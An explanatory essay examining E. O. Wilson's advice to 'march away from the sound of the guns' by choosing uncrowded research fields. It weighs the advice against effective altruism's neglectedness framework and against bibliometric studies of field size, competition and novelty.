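# E. O. Wilson's advice to "march away from the sound of the guns": choosing uncrowded research fields

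## What Wilson advised and why

"March away from the sound of the guns" is career advice from the American biologist Edward O. Wilson (1929–2021), who told young scientists to choose research subjects that few other people study rather than famous ones. Wilson spent his career at Harvard and became known for his research on ants. With the ecologist Robert MacArthur, he developed the theory of island biogeography, an account of how species arrive and die out on islands and in isolated patches of habitat. He later founded sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behavior in animals, and two of his books won Pulitzer Prizes. His advice resembles the neglectedness criterion of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, though there is no sign that either idea came from the other.

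Wilson's advice reverses a military maxim that troops who have lost touch with their commanders should march *to* the sound of the guns, because the army needs them where the fighting is. He called the maxim a rule for "lost battalions" in an interview published beside a review of his work, *Letters to a Young Scientist by Edward O. Wilson* (Harvey, 2013). His advice assumes that one more student in a famous field makes little difference, whereas an extra battalion can decide a battle.

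### The talk and the book

Wilson presented the rule as his Principle Number Three in *Advice to a young scientist* (2012), a talk at the TEDMED conference that April. He told the audience to watch the fighting from a distance, "but do not join the fray," and to make a fray of their own. *Letters to a Young Scientist* (2013), the book he had been preparing, states the principle more mildly. It drops the instruction not to join and suggests only that the reader "consider making your own fray."

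If a subject already has glamour, prize winners and large grants, Wilson wrote, "stay away from that subject." He compared a newcomer there to a private among decorated sergeants and generals. He still wanted readers to follow the news from the busy field and learn how it became prominent. But he advised them to work where established experts are not yet visibly competing, few people have won prizes, and the literature has not filled up with surplus data and mathematical models.

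All of these are signs of how crowded a subject is, measured by how many people already work on it or how much money it already receives. In the talk, Wilson had counted only people: "Judge opportunity by how few other students and researchers are on hand." He kept giving the advice for years, but the wording changed. In Harvard Gazette's *A melding of humanities, sciences*, an interview about a later book, "drums" replaces "guns."

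### A claim about careers and a claim about discovery

Wilson was claiming two things at once, and they need different evidence.

One reason is that a newcomer who works hard in a field with few active researchers can become the world authority, and in the book Wilson added that this can happen at a young age. If a dozen people in the world study something, anyone who joins them and keeps at it is soon among the leading experts. It is less obvious that anybody will pay for the expertise, but Wilson thought they would. He told the interviewer in Harvey's review that university faculties notice and promote people who are determined to become the authority on, for example, scorpions or the biology of Madagascar, "particularly if they produce."

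*Theoretical bandwagons*, a Small Pond Science blog post about how researchers sell their work, recommends the opposite of Wilson's advice to anyone who wants a guaranteed career. Such a person should do good experiments on whatever theory is popular, publish them in well-regarded journals, and repeat this a dozen times. Someone who follows a private passion cannot know whether anyone else will find it interesting. The two views may be compatible, because a fashionable topic could be the safer route to a job while an obscure one is the better route to eminence. Wilson was writing for people who wanted eminence.

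His other claim is about science itself. He said in the talk that advances come quickest in subjects that are not yet popular, "as measured in discoveries per investigator per year." A field can lead on this measure while producing fewer discoveries overall. If 10 people in a small field make 20 discoveries a year and 1,000 people in a large field make 500, the small field produces four times as many per researcher (2 versus 0.5), but the large field produces 25 times as many in total. Someone who cares only about how soon a disease is cured will look at the total.

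The measure has other problems. A plain count gives a new species of beetle the same weight as the structure of DNA. It is also an average over the people already in the field, and a newcomer might add more or less than that. Wilson gave his audience no numbers, only a remark that the talks before his had already demonstrated the point. His claim remains open until someone compares fields of different sizes, as several studies of scientific progress have tried to do.

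Wilson's claim about careers could be true even if his claim about discovery were false, because a person can become the world authority on a subject that yields few important discoveries.

### The conditions

People who quote the slogan tend to leave out Wilson's qualifications. He recommended a subject that "interests you and looks promising," not just an uncrowded one, and he said the chance of discovery is better there "all other things being equal." Other things seldom are equal, because fields often fill up when somebody finds a promising new method or a result that raises many further questions. A student comparing a crowded field with an empty one will usually find that they differ in much more than the number of researchers, and Wilson did not explain how to weigh promise against competition.

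Wilson wanted students to start out among other researchers. In the talk he insisted on broad training, an apprenticeship in ongoing research at a strong program, older mentors within that program, and friends of one's own age for mutual support. Only then did he advise looking for a way out. Strong programs with successful senior people are likely to be in well-populated fields, so a student would probably learn the trade in a crowded field and leave it afterward. Students need not work alone for long after leaving. Wilson believed that new ideas begin in one person's head, but he wrote in the same book that carrying them out at the frontier almost always takes several people's skills. He also admitted that the first efforts in an empty field may feel lonely and insecure.

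Near the end of the book, Wilson also wrote that successful research depends to a large degree on "choosing an important problem" and finding some way to solve it, even an imperfect one. He had said much the same in 2009, on stage with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He argued that a scientist gets only so many years and opportunities, and might as well spend them on something big, according to Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions* (2009).

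In thinly populated fields, the existing information is skimpy and hard to connect to the rest of knowledge, which puts some people off. Principle Number Four is meant to answer this worry. Wilson saw the difficulty as a reason to enter such a field, because every problem is an opportunity, and the harder the problem, the more important its solution is likely to be.

This is shaky as a general rule, because the solutions to many very hard problems would matter to almost nobody. Difficulty also lowers the chance of finding a solution at all, which Principle Four doesn't account for. The principle works better as reassurance for a nervous student, since a subject may look difficult only because nobody has yet done the early work of organizing it.

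### Wilson's own case

Wilson's advice came out of his own career and fits it closely. He recalled in the book that when he began, only about a dozen scientists in the world studied ants full-time, and he was able to publish original findings as an undergraduate. According to the magazine VQR, he joined Harvard's biology department as an assistant professor in 1956, the same year as Watson. Molecular biology was the field drawing the crowd, the "sound of the guns" in Wilson's advice. Watson thought university resources should go to it and, by Wilson's account, openly despised the older kind of biology that studies whole organisms.

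Rhodes (2021) describes in *Speaking Pheromone* how Wilson set out in the summer of 1958 to find the chemical that fire ants use to mark a trail to food. Wilson had noticed that ants laying a trail touch their stingers to the ground, so he cut tiny glands out of the rear segment of the body with jeweler's forceps and tested their contents on his laboratory colony. The venom and the other glands he tried first had no effect. Then he crushed Dufour's gland, a barely visible white speck that opens at the base of the stinger, and painted a line with it from the nest entrance into the feeding area. Workers poured out of the nest and ran back and forth along the line. No one had located the source of such a signal before. Harvard gave him tenure that year, when he was 29.

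Working alone with a magnifying glass and a pair of forceps, Wilson had opened up a subject in a few months, which is about as high as output per researcher gets. The next stage fits his slogan less well, because it depended on instruments from much busier fields. To identify the chemical, Wilson needed to combine the gas chromatograph and the mass spectrograph, as chemists in the petroleum and tobacco industries had recently learned to do, and he recruited three chemists who knew the techniques. They gathered roughly 100,000 ants from roadsides in Florida, but the more they purified the extract, the less the ants responded to it, and the team gave up. It took more than twenty years, until 1981, for a group at the US Department of Agriculture to work out the mixture. The trail is a blend of several pheromones, the chemicals that members of a species use to signal to one another, and the ants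 need all of them for the full response.

Working away from the guns was also uncomfortable. In *Search until you find a passion and go all out to excel* (Powell, 2014), Wilson recalled that he and MacArthur had been deeply worried about their field, which seemed likely to sink to third-line status at universities such as Harvard. Horgan's *A Profile of Biologist, Warrior, Poet, Philosopher Edward O. Wilson* traces sociobiology to this period, when Wilson responded to the worry by looking for rules of behavior that would cover all social animals. He did start a fray of his own when he extended the theory to humans. Colleagues accused him of supplying a justification for racism, and at a scientific meeting in 1978 a protester emptied a pitcher of water over his head.

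A smaller episode counts against Wilson's advice, because a field with few competitors also has few readers. In 1962 Wilson and his Harvard colleague William Bossert published the first general theory of how pheromone molecules spread and evolve. Half a century later he told Powell that it had not received much attention.

At the 2009 event with Watson, the Harvard Gazette reported, Wilson conceded that Watson had been right about the need for molecular and cellular biology to grow. His concession means that the crowded field was worth joining, and that it would have been a mistake for every biologist of that generation to follow his rule.

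Wilson's career shows that choosing an uncrowded field can work, but not how often it does, because people who chose an obscure subject and got nowhere do not publish books of advice. In *Beware survivorship bias in scientific careers advice*, Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy make this complaint about career advice in general, which comes from those who stayed in science and leave out the luck. One of the three got her first book through a Twitter hashtag that nobody had planned. Wilson was lucky too. A botany professor in Tennessee wrote to Harvard on his behalf, Harvard had a major ant collection, and a fellowship there paid for him to travel anywhere in the world and study what he liked. His success is weaker evidence that the strategy would work for a student who picks an equally empty subject without that backing.

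Knowing about this bias may not protect people much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment in which people saw examples of successful companies and then bet on a new one. Some participants saw only companies whose founders had dropped out of college, and others saw only companies whose founders had graduated. The examples swayed their bets even though they acknowledged that the selection was biased.

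The physicist Athene Donald raised another objection in *Advice from the Great and Good* (2013). She found the book an almost unbroken chain of successes whose lesson was to live as Wilson had, and doubted that it would help a condensed matter physicist or a synthetic chemist. She overstated her case in writing that Wilson had no experience of building laboratory experiments, since he had built them for his fire-ant work. But she was probably right that the advice suits a naturalist best. Late in life Wilson took up *Pheidole*, a genus of ants with more than 2,000 species, most of them still undescribed and unnamed. Finding an unclaimed subject is easy in a field that has thousands of them and uses cheap equipment, but may be impossible in one that depends on particle accelerators.

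### Two rival rules

In *Lessons for a Young Scientist*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees (2020) advised young scientists to multiply the importance of a problem by the probability of solving it, and pick the problem with the largest product. If one problem has an importance of 100 and a 1 percent chance of success, and another has an importance of 10 and a 30 percent chance, the products are 1 and 3. Rees's rule therefore favors the second problem, whereas Wilson's Principle Number Four would favor the first. Rees shares Wilson's dislike of crowding, and warns young physicists against all working on the unification of gravity and quantum theory. But his reason is that almost none of them will succeed, and the crowd matters only if it affects their chances. He also recommends busy fields, writing that it is especially gratifying to enter one that is advancing fast, with new techniques, better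 computers or bigger data sets.

Rees's product leaves out whether somebody else would have solved the problem anyway. A problem that twenty strong groups are about to solve might score very well for a student in one of them, who has a fair chance of getting there first, but the student's work would bring the solution only a few months sooner. Wilson's headcount is a crude way to account for this.

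The physicist Steven Weinberg advised students to choose a field by the state of its knowledge. In the late 1960s, a student at MIT told him that he preferred general relativity to particle physics because the principles of relativity were well understood and particle physics was a mess. In *Four golden lessons*, Weinberg (2003) wrote that this was a perfectly good reason to choose particle physics. "Go for the messes," he advised, because that is where creative work remains to be done. Wilson's empty fields are also messes, because their facts are skimpy and disconnected. But a mess can be crowded. By Weinberg's account, it took many theorists and experimenters to turn the confusion of the 1960s into the standard model, the theory that now describes the known elementary particles. A student who avoided crowded fields might have missed one of the most productive periods in modern physics.

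Weinberg added that scientists can rarely tell in advance which problems are important or whether a problem is solvable at a given moment, which complicates all three rules. Around 1900 several leading physicists tried to build a theory of the electron, and no one could have succeeded, because quantum mechanics did not exist yet. Wilson and his chemists were in a similar position in 1958, with 100,000 ants and instruments that could not separate the blend. The warning weakens Rees's rule most, since both numbers in its product are guesses, and it also weakens Wilson's requirement that a subject look promising. It affects the headcount less, because a student can find out fairly easily how many people work on a subject. That is an advantage, but it can also tempt students to use the headcount as a substitute for the two numbers that are harder to estimate.

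## Neglectedness in effective altruism

People in effective altruism want their limited time and money to do as much good as possible, so they compare whole problems before choosing one. *Cause Prioritization* gives the example of asking whether animal welfare deserves priority over existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Much as Wilson did, one thing they consider is how many people already work on each problem. They call this neglectedness and use it to judge how much one more person would add.

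### The formula

The best-known version of the neglectedness idea comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra person would do into three factors. Scale is how much solving the problem would improve the world. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people or dollars are already devoted to the problem.

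*Against neglectedness*, an essay attacking the framework, writes out the units:

- scale: good done per percentage point of progress on the problem
- solvability: percentage points of progress per 1 percent rise in resources
- neglectedness: percentage rise in resources per extra person

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose that solving 1 percent of a disease is worth 50 years of healthy life, and that a 1 percent increase in researchers solves another 0.1 percent of it. If 100 people study the disease, one more is a 1 percent increase and adds 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 healthy years. If only 4 people study it, one more is a 25 percent increase and adds 50 × 0.1 × 25 = 125 healthy years.

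In practice, the headcount or budget can largely determine the result. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for neglectedness runs from one full-time worker to a million, while its table for solvability covers only a ten-thousandfold range. The organization estimates that about $300 billion a year is spent on global health and under $100 million on efforts against factory farming, which makes factory farming more than 1,000 times as neglected.

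The equation is true by definition because its units cancel. *Against neglectedness* objects that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. A commenter replied that people find the three parts easier to estimate and compare than the whole, which is a fair defense. But an equation that is true by definition can't show that neglected problems are better. A problem with a twenty-fifth of the researchers might also have a twenty-fifth of the solvability, in which case a newcomer would gain nothing by choosing it. The argument for neglectedness works only if solvability doesn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

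### Why returns have to diminish

The marginal return is what one additional person or dollar adds to the total, and it diminishes when each addition contributes less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares this to picking fruit, where people take what they can reach and the next person needs a ladder. Malaria Consortium, a health charity, sends treatments first to the regions with the most malaria and the least medicine, so later donations save fewer lives. According to the guide, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300, whereas the cheapest programs today need around $3,000.

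The number of people already working on a problem is useful information for a newcomer only if the work has diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of hauling trash out of a backyard. Each load takes about as much work to remove as the last, so it hardly matters how many loads other people have already taken.

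How much a field's headcount matters depends on how fast returns diminish. If a field's output is the square root of its headcount, a field with 4 researchers produces 2 units and an equally important field with 100 produces 10. One more researcher would add about 0.24 units to the small field and about 0.05 to the large one. The table compares this assumption with three others.

| Output of a field | Per researcher, 4 people | Per researcher, 100 people | Next person adds, 4 people | Next person adds, 100 people |
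|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to headcount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of headcount | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Natural logarithm of headcount | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Square root, but nothing below 20 people | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

If a field's output grows with the square root of its size, a newcomer adds about five times as much to a field of four people as to a field of 100. If output grows with the logarithm, which flattens out faster, the newcomer adds about 22 times as much to the smaller field. But if a field achieves nothing until it has 20 people, the fifth person adds nothing and would contribute more by joining the field of 100.

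80,000 Hours generally assumes logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem. Solvability is then the same in both fields, and the formula gives a gap of 25 (100 divided by 4). The exact figure is nearer 22, because the formula works best for small additions and a fifth person is a large addition to four. Under square-root returns, a 1 percent increase in staff achieves five times as much in the large field, which reduces the 25-fold advantage in neglectedness to a fivefold gap. Assuming equal solvability in that case would overrate the small field by a factor of five.

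### Wilson's average and the next person

Wilson's measure, discoveries per investigator per year, corresponds to the "per researcher" columns, but the last two columns are more useful to a newcomer who wants to add as much as possible. The two measures often rank fields in the same order. If output is the square root of headcount, for example, the next person adds about half the current average in any field, so the rankings match. If output grows logarithmically, both measures still favor the same field, but its advantage is 7.5-fold on average output and 22-fold on what the next person adds.

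Average output per researcher differs sharply from what one more person would add when a field is nearly exhausted or just short of a threshold. If four people described every beetle on a small island in one year, their output per researcher would be very high, but a fifth person would have found nothing left to describe. If the field in the last row of the table had 19 people, its average would be zero, but a twentieth person would raise its output to about 4.5, more than anyone could add to the other fields in the example. A student who followed Wilson in comparing averages would join the beetle survey and avoid the field of 19.

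Effective altruists also have a different aim from Wilson's readers, who wanted discoveries and recognition. For those readers, it was enough that a subject was open and that colleagues would respect whoever mastered it. Effective altruists choose a problem for the good that solving it would do. Their formula leaves out recognition and includes scale as a separate factor, so a field whose discoveries would help nobody scores close to zero however few people work in it. The 80,000 Hours guide jokingly gives bringing back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued soft drink, as an example of a neglected problem. The formula also offers a way to weigh importance against competition, which Wilson's advice lacked.

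The two agree more about personal interest. 80,000 Hours treats personal fit as an extra score, worth up to a factor of 100, because the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A student who would be brilliant in the field of 100 but bored in the field of 4 could reasonably choose the field of 100 despite the 25-fold difference.

### Do returns to research diminish?

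Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, worked out why returns to a whole field might be logarithmic. *Areas of endeavour* assumes that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If a field has ten problems that take a year each, ten that take 10 years and ten that take 100, researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten in 10 years of labor, the next ten in another 100, and the last ten in another 1,000. Each batch brings roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much labor as the one before.

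The result doesn't depend on researchers knowing which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also modeled a field whose researchers divide their effort equally among all its unsolved problems. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the marginal return fell to about a quarter as total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. Doubling the number of problems closed much of that gap.

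Cotton-Barratt's assumption about value is the doubtful one, because it conflicts with Wilson's Principle Number Four, that the harder a problem is, the more its solution is likely to matter. If Wilson were right, returns would diminish more slowly than his model predicts, and crowded fields would look better.

Cotton-Barratt also warns that the logarithm can break down near the beginning or end of a field. This matters for Wilson's advice because uncrowded fields are often just beginning. 80,000 Hours similarly says in a note to its guide that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. Wilson's dozen ant specialists and the field of 4 would both be well under that number.

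The evidence from research is extensive but doesn't quite settle the question. 80,000 Hours cites work by four economists who found that crop yields, medicine and computer chips all need more and more research to keep advancing. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable consensus about the data, which show that a constant research effort doesn't keep progress constant by one common measure.

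That is a finding about change over time, and a person choosing between fields needs to know about crowding at a given moment. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) separates the two in a standard economic model:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort, and the left side is the rate at which technology improves, as a proportion of its current level. θ is a constant, β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra effort adds right now. If λ is 1, researchers don't get in each other's way, and doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is one half, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their number, as in the example above. Even if λ is 1, ideas could be getting harder to find because β is high, and in that case the number of researchers today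 would not indicate how much room is left.

A student should ask how much work people have already done in a field. If hundreds of people studied a subject for decades and then abandoned it, its easy discoveries have gone, even though it looks as uncrowded as a subject nobody has tried. 80,000 Hours makes this point about the search for a malaria vaccine, where the relevant figure is all the resources ever spent on it. Bed nets wear out after about two years, so for them it is enough to count recent spending.

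Another problem is that the left side of the equation measures proportional growth. A technology that improves from 100 to 110 grows by 10 percent, as does one that improves from 10,000 to 11,000, but the second gains a hundred times as much. If the goal is absolute gains, such as more lives saved, a falling growth rate doesn't prove that each researcher is achieving less.

### Work that pays only when it is finished

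Some research problems yield little value until they are completely solved. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives developing a vaccine and eliminating an infectious disease as examples. The essay argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant for such problems, because someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour of necessary work is equally valuable.

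When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Yet a commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* observed that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of making a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance.

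The same commenter defended logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose a field will have its breakthrough once it reaches some unknown size, and that this size is equally likely to fall in any of the ten doublings between 4 researchers and 4,096. The chance that it lies between 4 and 8 is one in ten, the same as the chance that it lies between 2,048 and 4,096. Covering the first range takes 4 more researchers, while covering the last takes 2,048. The early recruits are therefore a better bet, even though they usually won't produce a breakthrough. But once people know roughly what size is needed, as they did with the COVID vaccine, they should use that knowledge instead of the assumption.

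The first people to enter a new field also face extra obstacles. *A cause can be too neglected* lists those encountered while looking into fish bred as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes, which almost nobody works on. There was no body of knowledge to build on, any new organization would consist of beginners without mentors, and supporters would have to be persuaded to care about a problem they had never heard of. The essay treats these obstacles as a minor argument against new causes, because the first people in may learn that a cause is very promising, and later arrivals won't face the same obstacles. They may matter more to an individual student, who has to overcome them even though somebody else may benefit.

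Feng goes further and argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then leveling off. On this view, returns diminish from the start only where each contribution is independent of the others, as with bed nets. Feng's main example is solar power, which drew most of a record $386 billion of investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 and still supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. These figures show that there is plenty left to build, but not that the next dollar achieves more than the last, as increasing returns would require. The point about independence is stronger for research, where people constantly use one another's methods and results, as Wilson did when he relied on chemists' instruments to study ants.

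### Why is nobody working on it?

Suppose every donor and researcher had the same values and good information, and each went wherever one more person would do the most good. People would keep moving into the best problems until the marginal return there fell to that of the next best. Eventually, every problem that anyone worked on would offer the same marginal return. Nobody would work on the remaining problems because they offered less, so a newcomer looking for neglected problems would find the worst ones.

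The objection has some force even though nobody thinks the world is like that. If other people know something about a problem that a newcomer doesn't, their absence is a warning. Effective altruists should take it most seriously when choosing among causes that other effective altruists have already examined. In science, the experts who have stayed away from a subject may have looked at it and seen no way to make progress.

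80,000 Hours accepts the principle but disputes how often it applies. It says in its framework that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem "for bad reasons," and argues that such reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good. People give to victims they can see and to causes their friends already support. *Against neglectedness* gives an example that weakens its own case. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, it counted 4 that appeared to focus on factory farming. Differences in values can also leave good opportunities neglected. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about future generations should expect to find about ten times as much good left undone there, judged by their own values.

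Research on aging seems neglected for more than one reason. 80,000 Hours estimates that aging causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but only a few institutes work directly on preventing it. Many scientists believe the problem is very hard, which is a good reason to avoid it if they are right. Much relevant biomedical research also goes on under other names, so the field is less empty than it looks. Counting researchers doesn't reveal whether either reason applies or the field has been overlooked.

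Students have a better reason to avoid a crowded field when fashion drew the crowd. Wilson believed that scientists pile into subjects that offer prizes and large grants. If so, the number of people in a field partly reflects those rewards and is a weaker guide to what another person could discover there. The case for entering an empty field is strongest when a student can name a reason it is empty other than a lack of things to discover. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at new fields and at subjects on the border between two disciplines, which universities are especially likely to neglect.

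### Leverage

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, proposed an alternative that doesn't assume diminishing returns. They accepted the usual definition of neglectedness where returns are logarithmic. But when returns are linear, the usual formula gives a problem a higher solvability score merely because more people work on it, even though the problem has become no easier.

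Their version replaces solvability and neglectedness with overall easiness and leverage. Overall easiness is the average progress per unit of work from the start to a complete solution. Leverage is the progress that the next unit of work would bring, divided by that average. If a problem will take 1,000 researcher-years to solve, the average researcher-year solves 0.1 percent of it. If the next researcher-year would solve 0.3 percent, leverage is 3, and if it would solve 0.02 percent, leverage is 0.2.

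With diminishing returns, leverage falls as people join, so a field with few people scores well. With linear returns, leverage stays at 1 however many people work in the field. In the threshold example, leverage is zero for the field of 4 and very high for the field of 19. A crowded field can also have high leverage if a new instrument has just made many old questions answerable.

Leverage is closer than headcount to what a newcomer wants to know, but it is much harder to measure. A student can count a field's researchers in an afternoon, but nobody knows how many researcher-years an unsolved problem will take, and in basic science it may not even be clear what a complete solution would look like. A headcount is still a useful clue to leverage if there is some evidence of diminishing returns in similar fields.

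## What studies of science show about crowded and uncrowded fields

Researchers have analyzed millions of papers to see how subjects of different sizes developed and what became of unusual work. Their findings bear on Wilson's claims about both discovery and careers. The cleanest test of his advice would randomly assign a few thousand students to crowded and uncrowded subjects and follow them for thirty years, but nobody has done this.

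All of these studies face a selection problem. People who choose obscure topics differ from people who don't. They may be bolder or better funded, or they may have failed to get into a popular laboratory. The topics differ too, since some may be obscure because there is little in them to find. Survivorship bias also affects these studies, as it does career advice, because projects that fail often leave no paper. The number of competitors may therefore have nothing to do with how well work in obscure fields turns out.

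### New ideas in large fields

The broadest comparison is Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). It covers about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in the Web of Science, a database that divides research into 241 subjects, and measures a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

In large fields, the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year. The rank correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000, where 1 would mean the order stayed the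 same.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on. The table shows how many papers score in the top 5 percent of all papers. The first two columns are their estimates, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive | Gain per 1,000 extra papers |
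|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 | 2.7 |

A paper in the smallest field is about 15 times as likely to be highly disruptive as a paper in the largest. That fits Wilson's claim about output per researcher if people in both fields publish at similar rates. The largest field still produces the largest number of highly disruptive papers. Each tenfold increase in field size adds a similar number of them (272, then 240), which is roughly the logarithmic pattern that 80,000 Hours assumes.

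This calculation treats fields of different sizes as if they were one field growing, and it depends on how well the score measures originality. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors cite famous papers to show where their own work belongs. If that is right, an original paper in a large field could get a low score merely because everyone who cites it also cites the classics. In molecular biology, the crowded field of Wilson's youth, the same article has been the most cited every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that it would be hard to call the field stagnant.

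Their other explanation is that when new ideas arrive too fast, they compete with one another before any can gain a following. In 1980, a successful paper in a field with 1,000 papers a year typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1 percent by citations. In a field with 100,000, most papers never reached it, and those that did took less than a year. A student whose idea needs time to win people over has some reason to prefer the smaller field.

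Selection is a serious concern because a field may grow large after its members find a set of ideas worth developing. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out. The evidence against selection as the full explanation is that the patterns also appear within single fields as they grow, and that size still matters after they account for the passage of time. But the 241 subjects they studied are far broader than the fields Wilson had in mind. His dozen ant specialists would have made up a small part of one subject, and the study can't show whether an uncrowded specialty is harmed by crowding in the larger subject around it.

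### Racing to publish first

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. This public archive records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which gave Hill and Stein a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations.

They analyzed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. To estimate how important a protein looked beforehand, they predicted its citations from facts already known, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. Teams were 3.8 percentage points more likely to race each other on the proteins with higher predicted importance, up from about 6 percent. Researchers finished the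 structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the greater difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of it. The gap remained, though somewhat smaller, when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, which suggests it isn't only a result of careless scientists favoring glamorous proteins. It was also smaller among structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to solve a wide variety of proteins and have less reason to care about publishing first. In a survey experiment in several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers perceived. Those who perceived more reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks.

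Four checks gave consistent results, so selection is unlikely to explain this finding. Competition to be first probably makes scientists rush and do worse work. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Teams race over particular projects, so the result supports a narrower rule than Wilson's, which is to avoid crowded projects rather than crowded fields. Even among the most important proteins, teams raced to solve only slightly more than 10 percent. A student could have joined structural biology, a busy field, and picked a protein that nobody else was solving. Races also produce the most important structures a little sooner, a benefit that the quality scores leave out.

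### Unusual work and its rewards

Wilson's claim about careers needs evidence about individual scientists. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013; journal version 2015), used about 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals biomedical researchers had studied together. A project could stick to known pairings, link two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a new chemical. Repeats made up 85.8 percent of the pairings in papers. Papers that only repeated known pairings averaged 8.38 citations in their first three years, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical.

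Those averages cover only projects that led to a published paper. Suppose 100 researchers start safe projects and 90 publish, while another 100 study new chemicals and 50 publish. The papers on new chemicals get 54 percent more citations each, but the researchers who attempted them average about 6.5 citations, compared with 7.5 for those who chose safe projects. By this measure, projects on new chemicals are worth attempting only if they succeed at least 65 percent as often as safe ones. Foster and colleagues thought that unlikely, but they had no record of failed projects and relied on judgment.

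Foster and colleagues suggested that scientists take risks anyway because they hope for something bigger than steady citations. Articles by winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than ordinary articles did. That should encourage Wilson's readers, but it doesn't show that taking risks won the prizes, because talented people with secure jobs may both take more risks and win more prizes. Foster and colleagues left open whether high achievers take more chances, see further ahead or are "simply luckier."

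A further problem with using this study to defend Wilson is that novel work can take place in a crowded field. Winners of the most elite prizes were also unusually likely to make new connections within an established cluster of chemicals, where a community of specialists was ready to notice them. Wilson's theory of pheromones lacked such an audience.

### Genes that nobody studies

A gene is closer to Wilson's idea of an open subject, because a biologist can pick one that has almost no literature. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues found that 27 percent of human protein-coding genes had never been the focus of a full paper, and they investigated why.

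Convenience and habit explain much of why some genes are studied more than others. Fifteen physical and biological properties, such as how abundant a gene's products are in various tissues, predicted fairly well how many papers the gene had attracted (a rank correlation of about 0.6). Biologists already suspected that these properties made a gene easy or hard to study with traditional methods. Scientists also kept studying the same genes. The 16 percent of genes that they had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

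Stoeger and colleagues then compared the attention genes receive with genetic evidence of their importance, such as whether people tolerate losing the gene or whether its variants are associated with disease. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to have such evidence, but received 13 times as much attention. So attention does rise with importance, but far more steeply than the evidence warrants. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, yet until recently nobody had followed it up.

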